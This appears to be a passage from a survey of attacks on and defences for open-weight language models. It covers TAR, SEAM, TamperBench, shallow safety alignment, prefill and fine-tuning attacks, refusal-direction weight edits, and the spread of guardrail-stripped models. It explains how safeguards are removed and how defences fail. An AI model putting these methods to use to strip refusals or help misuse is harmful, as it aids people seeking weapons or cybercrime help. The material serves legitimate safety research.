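A developer who can't control what happens after release can try to prepare the weights for it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this by attacking the model repeatedly during its own training. Their method, called TAR, takes the current weights, runs a short fine-tuning attack on a copy, measures how harmful the copy has become, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, it looks for the weights that minimise

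$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta))\big]+L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

Here $A$ is a simulated attack, and $A(\theta)$ is the weights it produces from the original weights $\theta$. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is high when the attacked model is harmful, $L_{\text{keep}}$ is high when the unattacked model has lost ordinary abilities, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. TAR penalises harmful behaviour at $A(\theta)$, whereas ordinary refusal training penalises it at $\theta$.

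The choice of $L_{\text{harm}}$ mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible, it learned to resist only the first few steps of each simulated attack, and the attacker recovered quickly after that. To keep the model from answering questions about weapons, they rewarded it for spreading its probability as evenly as possible across possible next tokens, and it eventually kept doing so throughout the simulated attack. To preserve refusals, they rewarded it for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack.

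The simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, while the tests used up to 26 different attacks that ran for 500 steps by default. Before any defence, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 70.5% of a set of questions related to biological weapons. TAR reduced this to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and accuracy averaged 35.2% after the attacks. None of the four other methods compared kept average accuracy after the attacks below 61%.

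A determined attacker would use the attack that works best, so the average can understate what they would get. If 22 of the 26 attacks had left the score at 29% and four had restored it to 70%, the average would still have been about 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues report that nearly all the attacks left the score near chance, but that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning methods that train only a few weights, which are also the cheapest to use.

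TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Both versions of the defence also made the model worse at harmless tasks. The biology version lowered its general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%, and the refusal version lowered its conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

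### SEAM: making harmful training destructive

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method that allows harmful fine-tuning but is meant to make it ruin the model's other abilities.

Training works by computing a gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each weight, and moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Let $g_h$ be the gradient for harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient for ordinary tasks. An attacker's step of size $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_h$. For a small step, its effect on the loss for ordinary tasks is

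$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_h)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,\langle g_h,g_b\rangle$$

If the two gradients point the same way, training on harmful examples also improves the model at ordinary tasks. If they point in opposite directions, $\langle g_h,g_b\rangle$ is negative and the loss on ordinary tasks rises. SEAM therefore trains the model to minimise

$$\beta\cos(g_h,g_b)+\alpha L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta)-\log L_h(\theta)$$

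The cosine is lowest when the gradients are directly opposed. The second term teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and the third raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker has to take more of the damaging steps. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms. When Wang and colleagues left out the cosine term, the attacks had little effect on the model's general abilities, which confirms that this term causes the collapse.

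SEAM reduces a model's ordinary performance far less than TAR does. On Llama 2 7B, the average score on four general tests fell only from 51.6% to 50.8%, and customers could still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks about as well as before. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the defence on seven categories of harm and had the attacker use the others. The most aggressive attack gave the undefended model a harmfulness score of 77.5% and left its general abilities nearly intact. The defended model's harmfulness score was zero, and its general score fell to 26.6%, close to guessing on some of the tests.

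The weakest attack in the same experiment, however, narrowly compromised the defended model under Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires harmfulness above 10% and a general score above 30%. The attack raised harmfulness to 11.7% and left the general score at 49.7%. It was still much less effective than on the undefended model, where harmfulness reached 27.1%.

The formula also shows how the protection could fail, because it describes a small step from the released weights, and the gradients change as the weights move. SEAM can make the gradients oppose each other at the start, but nothing keeps them opposed after hundreds of steps, or under an attack designed to preserve the model's abilities. SEAM withstood several adaptive attacks that Wang and colleagues tested, including training on a mixture of harmful and harmless data, but they left attacks that pursue one specific harmful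 task while protecting general ability to future work. An attacker whose model collapses still has the original file and loses only the time spent on the failed run.

Neither defence was designed for an attacker who skips fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports attacks that got past both without fine-tuning, though TAR held up better.

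### TamperBench's worst cases

Tamirisa et al. and Wang et al. each designed a defence and then chose the attacks to test it. *TamperBench* applies the same attacks to many models and searches for the attack settings that work best on each. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. Of its nine attacks, six fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one perturbs its activations. It runs 40 search trials for each attack on each model, or 360 per model.

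The StrongREJECT scoring system rates each response from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. The search then picks the most harmful result among those that kept at least 90% of the model's original score on a general knowledge test. Without this requirement, the search would often pick broken models. For example, fine-tuning all of Qwen3-8B's weights for maximum harmfulness cut its knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

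Even with the cap, the worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for all 21 models. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defences, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The average over the malicious attacks on these same models was 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker who picked one of the methods without knowing which was best would usually have done nearly as well.

The most effective attack overall was a form of jailbreak-tuning, the method that Murphy and colleagues had used on commercial services. It averaged 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.81 to 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples. The attack on activations was comparatively mild on the 7 and 8 billion parameter models. This result is weak evidence about activation attacks in general, because suppressing the refusal direction is also an activation attack and is equivalent to a weight edit that works very well. The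 nine attacks don't include that edit, so the worst case may be higher.

Smaller trials on two larger models gave similar results. Qwen3-32B reached 0.88, and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples. These trials show no sign that size protects a model, though the largest open models today are many times bigger than these two.

The defended versions did little better than the original Llama 3 8B. TAR did best, reducing the worst case by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. Eight points of that loss came from answering in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The cap is relative to each model's own score before the attack, so the tampered TAR model could pass while scoring far lower on the test than an undefended one. Its harmful answers were probably less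 useful as well, which is a form of protection, but honest users also get worse answers.

*TamperBench* also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, and again found none that both withstood the full set of attacks and kept the model useful. Some worked against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, tuned for this attack, lowered Qwen3-8B's post-attack harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. After full-strength fine-tuning, the score was 0.82 or more with the same defence. Such defences may therefore be useful when a company's training data accidentally includes a few harmful examples, even if they fail against an attacker.

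StrongREJECT doesn't check whether the instructions in a response would work, so all these scores measure only willingness and apparent quality.

### Hundreds of steps or thousands

Research on tamper resistance usually reports how many fine-tuning steps a defence survives. Casper and colleagues reviewed this work and found that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the best defences at several hundred. *TamperBench* cites this large gap as a reason for standard tests. In a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper gave an even lower estimate of a few dozen steps, or "a couple hundred at best".

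| What the number describes | Fine-tuning steps |
|---|---|
| Simulated attacks in TAR's training | 64 |
| Default attack in SEAM's tests | 250 |
| Default attack in TAR's tests | 500 |
| Resistance that defence papers often report | Thousands or tens of thousands |
| Best resistance that outside testers found | Several hundred |

The amount of training in one step depends on the batch size, which is the number of examples the model learns from, and the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move. With four examples per batch, as in SEAM's default test, 250 steps cover 1,000 examples, while with 64 per batch they would cover 16,000. A defence can survive thousands of small steps and fail after a few hundred larger ones, so the number of steps it survives means little without the batch size and learning rate.

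A more serious problem is that developers usually test a defence against a fixed attack. Zloczower and colleagues cite an earlier re-examination of TAR and one other defence, in which changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule or the data was enough to overturn the original conclusions. An attacker can vary all of these and doesn't need to know in advance which change will work.

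Zloczower and colleagues then tested what happens if the attacker keeps the same attack but trains for longer. They sorted 15 defences into two groups. Most, including TAR, are meant to keep harmful training from working, and the others, including SEAM, are meant to make it destroy the model. All of them are built for a limited attacker, such as one who moves the weights only a short distance or trains for a few simulated steps. Once the weights move beyond the range a defence was built for, nothing maintains its protection.

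To test this, they applied six of the defences to four models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, with three passes through the data at each of three learning rates. TAR and SEAM weren't among the six. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it started. This alone is a weak result, since any increase would count, but the average increase was 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one.

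Some defences worked better than others. VAA kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, and in several other runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability. Those runs might count as successes for the defence under a rule like *TamperBench*'s 10% cap. But a developer can't tell beforehand which model a defence will suit, and training for longer costs little compared with developing the model. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, because they could then train their own model. An attacker could train for far more than 500 steps before reaching that limit.

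Casper thinks filtering dangerous material out of the original training data improves tamper resistance about tenfold, which would make it more effective than any of these methods.

### How common altered models have become

Most people who use an altered model download it from someone who removed the safeguards and uploaded the result. So even a defence that stopped 99 out of 100 attackers would give limited protection if the remaining one published the altered weights.

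WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, says that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, listed more than 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed by direct editing, compared with about 600 in 2024. A research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security says these models now outnumber those whose safeguards were removed by other means. In late 2025, Casper counted about 7,000 models without safeguards, apparently including both kinds. These counts depend on how uploaders label their models, and the same altered model may appear several times in different formats. The number of distinct models is therefore probably smaller, but labeling and duplication are less likely to explain the tenfold growth.

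New software is a large part of the reason. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, Financial Times reporters describe removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The developer of the program they used told them that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it since its release in 2025, and had downloaded those models 13 million times. He has an interest in showing that his software is popular, and the download count may overstate the number of users, since one person or automated system can download a file many times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

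Google didn't dispute that the method works. It called the removal of safeguards "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it tests its models thoroughly before release. A person close to Meta told the newspaper that the company assesses its open models' capabilities first and holds back any that could pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Neither company claims that its models' refusals will survive, so the case for release in both replies depends mainly on what the models can do.

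There is much less evidence about how people use these models, because they run on private computers. The Financial Times and Alice, a company that sells AI safety testing, got altered models to answer questions about chemical and biological weapons and to write code for stealing credit card details. NPR reports that someone in a chat room supporting Islamic State claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended the removal software to another user who wanted to make scam calls. Both of NPR's examples are anecdotes, and the first is unverified. Some people also have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Alice's chief executive mentions cybersecurity research, and a scientist at the consortium says police could use one to simulate terrorist attacks.

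Hosting sites could remove altered models or restrict access to them. This would make the models harder for casual users to find, but the developer of the safeguard-removal software told NPR that he was preparing for such a ban. Casper and colleagues add that open models are often modified and redistributed several times in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible when one causes harm.

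## Why one weakness in training can show on all three surfaces

Attack strings, prefills and short fine-tuning runs may exploit the same flaw. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that refusal training mostly changes the model's behaviour over the first few tokens of a response, which they called shallow safety alignment. They reused the 330 harmful requests and the GPT-4 judge from a 2023 study of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, also led by Xiangyu Qi, and counted only responses with the highest harmfulness score.

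The experiments used Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, small open models from Meta and Google that are now several generations old. Each company had published a base version, trained only to continue text, and an aligned version that had also gone through refusal training, so researchers could compare the two directly.

### What refusal training changed

The aligned Llama model began its response with one of two stock refusal phrases for 96.1% of the harmful requests, and the aligned Gemma model began with a single phrase for 96.7%. To test the effect of these openings, Qi and colleagues placed a refusal at the start of the base models' responses. Without one, the base Llama model gave a harmful response to 68.6% of the requests. A five-word apology and refusal reduced the rate to 2.1%, and four other refusal phrases reduced it to between 5.4% and 16.4%. The same five words reduced the base Gemma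 model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that people seldom refuse a request and then fulfill it.

The next step was to measure where the aligned and base models differ. Take a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$. At position $k$, the divergence between the two models is

$$d_k=\sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

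where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the models give each token the same probability. For both Llama and Gemma, $d_k$ was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next token much as the base model would.

This pattern alone is weak evidence of a flaw in safety training. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar fading difference between base and chat models outside safety. The difference probably fades because the opening of any response determines much of what follows.

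Qi and colleagues tested this more directly by giving the aligned Llama model the first five tokens of a harmful answer. It continued harmfully for 42.1% of requests, compared with almost none when it wrote its own opening. Ten tokens raised the rate to 51.5%, and 40 tokens to 57.0%. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, where the two models also differ most.

### Why training rewards the shortcut

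Let $h$ be a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. The probability of the whole answer is

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_1\mid x)\;p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can bring this close to zero by lowering the first factor alone. Even if the second factor were 1, the model would look safe to anyone who let it write its own first token.

The usual training methods do little to lower the second factor. In supervised training, the model imitates responses written by people, and nobody naturally writes an answer that starts with harmful instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on responses the model generates. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, training can rarely penalise what follows a harmful opening. If one response in 10,000 opens some other way, a run that scores 50,000 responses will include about five such cases.

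Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why the later words of a refusal teach the model little. When training makes a token more probable, it raises the token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a 2% probability, $1-p$ is 0.98. If it gives a later word 95%, because that word follows naturally from the earlier ones, $1-p$ is only 0.05. The model therefore learns mostly from the words that start the refusal.

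Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the probabilities of later tokens come arbitrarily close to one. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities did rise sharply after the opening, but Lyu and colleagues don't claim that the probabilities met this assumption, and they describe values around 0.5 as already high for free text. A token with a probability of 0.5 still gets about half the maximum push from training. The explanation is plausible, but it accounts better for a bias towards learning on the early tokens than for a complete lack of learning on later ones.

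### How each surface reaches the opening

Write $r$ for the probability that a response to some harmful request opens with a refusal, $u$ for the probability that it turns out harmful after any other opening, and $u_{\text{ref}}$ for the probability that it turns out harmful even after a refusal. Then

$$P(\text{harmful})=(1-r)\,u+r\,u_{\text{ref}}$$

If the hypothesis is right, refusal training brings $r$ close to 1 but barely changes $u$. The last term stays small because even a base model usually continues a refusal safely. The model's safety then depends almost entirely on $r$.

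An attacker with text-only access looks for an input that lowers $r$. Qi and colleagues point out that the standard search for attack strings maximises only the probability of a compliant opening. The method works, which suggests that a model that has started to comply is unlikely to stop and refuse a sentence later.

An attacker with decoding access doesn't have to change the model's preferences. Resending a request or raising the temperature exploits the share $1-r$ of responses that don't open with a refusal, and prefilling the response makes the harmful rate roughly $u$.

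Fine-tuning lowers $r$ by changing the weights. Qi and colleagues trained the aligned Llama model on the 100 harmful examples from the 2023 study, in batches of 64, and tested it every two steps. The attack success rate was 1.5% at the start, 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens had the largest gradients, and the model's predictions for them changed the most. Six steps are only three or four passes through 100 examples, so it makes sense that the attack mainly undid something small.

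The same analysis could explain why fine-tuning on harmless data does damage. Chat training makes a model assign very high probability to a friendly preamble at the start of a helpful reply, but replies in task data usually start with the answer. The first tokens therefore get unusually large updates, and Qi and colleagues suspect that these also disturb the openings of refusals. Fine-tuning on conversation summaries raised the harmful rate to 22.1% in the first ten steps, and hundreds more steps added only about three points. With database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end.

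### Training a model to recover

If a high $u$ is the problem, a developer can train the model to refuse after a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues built training examples that start with part of a harmful answer and then switch abruptly to a refusal. With $s$ for the refusal and $h_{\le k}$ for the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, the training minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(s\mid x,h_{\le k})$$

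Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The training data contained 256 harmful requests, plus harmless instructions with the model's original answers to preserve its other behaviour. After training, the model diverged much more from the base model over the later tokens of harmful answers, so the training had deepened the refusals in the intended sense.

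Their other repair does not change $u$ and is meant to stop fine-tuning from lowering $r$. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 2 7B Chat for both repairs. The rates for computed strings and sampling settings were measured on the same 330 requests.

| Attack | No repair | Recovery training | Restrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% | – |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% | – |
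| Computed attack string | 36.5% | 18.4% | – |
| Many sampling settings, worst response | 54.9% | 11.3% | – |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% |
| Fine-tuning on innocuous-looking examples | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% |
| Fine-tuning with a secret trigger, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% |

Recovery training helped against every attack listed, with little loss in answer quality. Judges preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, and the retrained model's 49.5% of the time. Because a single change to training helped against text, decoding and weight attacks, there is good evidence that the attacks have something in common. But half of the safety examples were ordinary refusals, so some of the improvement may have come from more refusal training rather than the added depth.

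The gains are also uneven. Prefill nearly stopped working, but the tests used openings of up to 40 tokens, well within the 100-token limit used in training. Computed strings still succeeded about half as often as before. Harmful fine-tuning still produced harmful answers to more than half of the requests, and training with a secret trigger kept most of its effect. Fine-tuning can evidently undo a model's learned ability to recover, and an attacker who trains on complete harmful answers raises $u$ as well as lowering $r$.

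Harmless fine-tuning damaged the retrained model much less than the original. After training on the conversation summaries, the retrained model's harmful rate was 2.1%, against 23.4% for the original. Recovery training therefore protects better against accidental damage by honest customers than against deliberate attacks.

### Restraining changes to the first tokens

The restrained objective compares the model during fine-tuning with the aligned model it started from. It multiplies the update for the token at position $t$ by

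$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\,\log\frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token ten times more probable than it was. With $\beta_t=2$, the next update for that token has only 2% of its normal size. With $\beta_t=0.1$, it keeps 89%. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for everything after that, so the objective holds the opening in place and lets the rest of the response change.

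This produced some of their best evidence for the hypothesis. With a restraint value of 0.1 at every position, fine-tuning on harmful examples still raised the attack success rate to 86.2%. Tightening the restraint on only the first five tokens lowered the rate to 4.6%. A value of 2 at every position lowered it further, to 0.5%, but the model learned new tasks less well. The loss was by far the worst in school mathematics, where the model solved 2.1% of the problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.4% when the restraint was mainly on the opening tokens. Gemma showed a similar pattern of protection and lost no accuracy in mathematics.

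Before the first update, the two models are identical, so the logarithm is zero, $w_t$ is 1, and the method does not yet restrain changes to the opening of the response. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without that warm-up, fine-tuning on harmful examples reached 29.1% despite the restraint, and fine-tuning on the innocuous-looking ones reached 69.6%, not far below the 79.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

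When the fine-tuning data was harmless, the warm-up provided nearly all the protection. Fine-tuning on the conversation summaries raised the harmful rate to 23.4% with neither measure and 23.1% with the restraint alone. The rate was 3.8% with the warm-up alone and 3.2% with both. A provider could add a warm-up at almost no cost, and these figures suggest it would prevent much of the accidental damage in a model of this kind.

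A provider would need both measures against deliberate attacks, and neither can protect downloaded weights, which is also true of other defences that act during fine-tuning. The attacks in these tests also weren't designed to get around the restraint. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks may defeat either of their repairs.

### Attacks that damage more than the opening

If the hypothesis is right and fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards mainly by changing how its responses open, then starting a response with a refusal should make the model safe again, just as it made the base models safe. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat in *No Two Devils Alike* and got a different result.

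Leong and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on ten explicitly harmful examples and another on ten innocuous-looking ones, of the kind that moderation tools had failed to flag in the 2023 study. Both copies became about equally harmful, averaging about 4.5 out of 5. The researchers then started each response with part of a genuine refusal. Even after 50 tokens of refusal, the models produced unsafe content about half as often as with no refusal. The innocuous-looking examples did more damage in this test. In the formula above, $u_{\text{ref}}$ was no longer small, so the attacks had changed more than how the models began their responses.

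The attacks also had different effects inside the model. A model processes each token in a series of layers, and in the original Llama model a simple probe could distinguish harmful and harmless requests from about the 14th layer onwards. Training on harmful examples sharply reduced the probe's accuracy beyond the 19th layer. Accuracy barely changed after training on the innocuous-looking examples, so that copy of the model still represented harmful requests as harmful even though it answered them.

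Even at the first token, where both attacks made refusals less likely, their effects differed in size. The harmful examples lowered the logits of typical refusal words by 7.0 on average, and the innocuous-looking examples lowered them by 3.9. Relative to a word whose logit stays the same, a drop of 7.0 makes a word about 1,100 times less likely, and a drop of 3.9 makes it about 50 times less likely.

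These results come from one old model and two attacks. Leong and colleagues used a different judge, a classifier that flags any unsafe content, so their rates aren't directly comparable with Qi's. The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because divergence shows where a model's predictions change most, and a smaller change later in the response can still decide whether the model sticks to a refusal. Both attacks work partly through the opening, as Qi's account says, but a defence that protects only the opening would miss their later effects.

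Lyu and colleagues raise a related objection using an attack that doesn't change the weights. They found that a model can be turned towards harmful content deep into a refusal, and that a safe opening doesn't prevent this. They argue that models need to learn to recover at any point in a response. Their defence trains a model on the most damaging of several randomly placed harmful passages. It made the model more robust to this attack and remained competitive with other defences against prefill attacks.

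More recent papers differ on how far the evidence supports the hypothesis. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence applies to selected models and settings and doesn't establish that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls post-training alignment fundamentally shallow, citing the few-token effect, the single refusal direction, and the small share of neurons that safety depends on. These findings can all be true. Activations along the refusal direction could determine whether the opening is a refusal, and the opening could then determine most of the rest. An attacker who suppresses the direction would be intervening one stage earlier than an attacker who writes the opening.

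### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model may produce thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer. The decision to refuse could come at any point before the answer starts, so a hypothesis about the first few tokens of a response needs restating for these models. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for the decision in four open models. For each of 1,946 requests, they generated five chains of reasoning and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed on whether to refuse far more often than answers from different chains. Whether the model refuses therefore depends on the reasoning as well as the request.

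They then took requests whose outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought, 32 for each of two models, and regenerated the response from successive points in the reasoning. In a small Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused or complied. Two first sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to almost certain refusal or almost certain compliance. This is another case of shallow alignment, here at the start of the reasoning. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually. OpenAI had trained that model to reason about safety rules, which may explain the difference, but so may its larger size.

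Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more sceptical about the value of the reasoning. They trained a probe on each model's activations at the first reasoning token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The word at that position was almost useless for predicting refusal. The predictive information appeared in the activations near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

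They also cut the reasoning off at various points and generated eight answers from each. They measured disagreement as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of those answers that are refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0.19 when 95% agree. Average disagreement was already below 0.2 after a fifth of the reasoning. Switching the reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Reasoning did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

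Both studies tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and their results overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests where the reasoning mattered and found that the models decided gradually. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, many of which probably had an obvious answer. The results suggest that current open reasoning models usually decide early, but that reasoning can still change the outcome in harder cases.

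In some models the failure comes at the end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to track the refusal signal from the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In several poorly protected models, the signal stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer, then collapsed. In better-protected ones, such as Qwen3's reasoning models, it dropped little or not at all. They traced the collapse to a small number of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling about 3% of these heads brought attack success below 10%. However, the probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may partly detect a harmful topic. The effect of disabling the heads is firmer evidence that something at this point suppresses refusals.

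Reasoning models also seem harder to alter with a single edit. When Yamaguchi and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction, all four models complied more, but less reliably than the older chat models Arditi tested, and their scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of the original value. Yet controlling the start of the response remains effective. The three safest of the 32 open models Li and colleagues tested all reason before answering, but across all 32, a planted opening still multiplied the attack success rate by 3.4 on average.

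Developers now disagree about where to put the safety decision, and Chen and colleagues put it before the reasoning. They train a small classifier on the decisions of a safer model, often the same model with its reasoning switched off. They then train the reasoning model so that its activations, averaged over the whole prompt, predict the classifier's decision. Across six open models, this cut the success rate of one automated prompt attack from 44–69% to under 4%. They compared their method with other defences using only prompt attacks, so the comparison provides little evidence about attackers who write the opening of the model's output.

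*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to assess the conversation first and then write a decision token. The divergence from the model before this training is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The paper argues that this removes the single point of attack that shallow alignment creates, but it also reports that overwriting the decision makes the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. An attacker who can write into the response would therefore still be able to target the decision, though the paper finds that training also made the reply after it harder to redirect.

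## Defences that hold on one surface and fail on another

Recovery training helped against prompts, prefills and fine-tuning because all of them work partly through the start of the response. Most defences have a narrower effect, and an attacker with a different kind of access can often avoid them. A harmful request succeeds only if the model complies, the necessary information is available to it, and no filter blocks the answer. As a rough guide,

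$$S\approx c\,k\,f$$

where $c$ is the chance that the model complies, $k$ is the chance that it has the information, either in its weights or in the prompt, and $f$ is the chance that the answer gets past the filters. The three aren't really independent, but the formula helps to show where each defence acts. External filters lower $f$. Refusal training lowers $c$, and TAR and SEAM mostly try to keep it low. Filtering the training data lowers $k$. A test that finds $S$ near zero doesn't reveal which factor is small, and that determines which attackers can raise it again.

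### Filters stay with the provider

Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of one set of attack prompts from 14% to 0.5%. Someone who runs a model on their own machine has no reason to run a filter, so $f$, the fraction of attacks that get past the filter, is 1, and only the success rate without a filter matters.

A test of a whole service measures the model and its filters together. Suppose testers send 1,000 attack prompts and get five harmful answers. The model may have complied five times while the filters caught nothing, or it may have complied 505 times while the filters caught 500. In both cases, the service gives harmful answers to 0.5% of the prompts. If the developers then published the weights, people could run the model without the filters, and the first model would comply with 0.5% of those prompts and the second with about half.

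Developers who offer a model as a service before publishing its weights face the same problem. They can learn from the trial period how people use the model, but a low rate of misuse with filters in place is poor evidence of how much misuse will occur without them.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires studying what it can do after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it could keep its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser.

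On one biology test that calls for long written answers, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts. Part of the gain came from better biology skills rather than the loss of refusals, but the zero clearly didn't measure the release version's knowledge of biology. The fine-tuned version still fell far short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that task. A refusal rate couldn't have revealed either this weakness or the high score on the written test.

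Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing. Even so, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse on most of the tests than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but it did test the model that attackers would have.

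### A direct edit against defences built for fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM are built into the weights, so an attacker can't simply leave them out. TAR trains a model to stay safe after simulated fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested both with two attacks that involve no fine-tuning: a direct weight edit that suppresses the refusal direction, and a prefill with a fixed, generic opening.

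They applied the defences to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of harmful requests: BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench. A classifier judged whether each response was harmful. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest success rate across the three sets:

| Model | Plain request | Fixed opening | Direct edit |
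|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 5–13% | 10–20% | 85–97% |
| SEAM | 0–2% | 6–10% | 73–96% |
| TAR | 4–29% | 9–27% | 26–62% |

SEAM otherwise performed very well, but editing the weights made it nearly as vulnerable as the undefended model. The edit also didn't trigger the collapse that SEAM is meant to cause. When Kuo and colleagues applied a single edit to all requests, the SEAM model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

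The comparison somewhat favours the edit, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of it and counted a request as a success if any version worked. This also gave the judge 96 chances to make a mistake on each request. But trying many versions explains little of the result. A single version, chosen in advance using separate requests, still succeeded against SEAM on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests. On HarmBench, one version succeeded on only 8% of requests, but five together succeeded on 90%.

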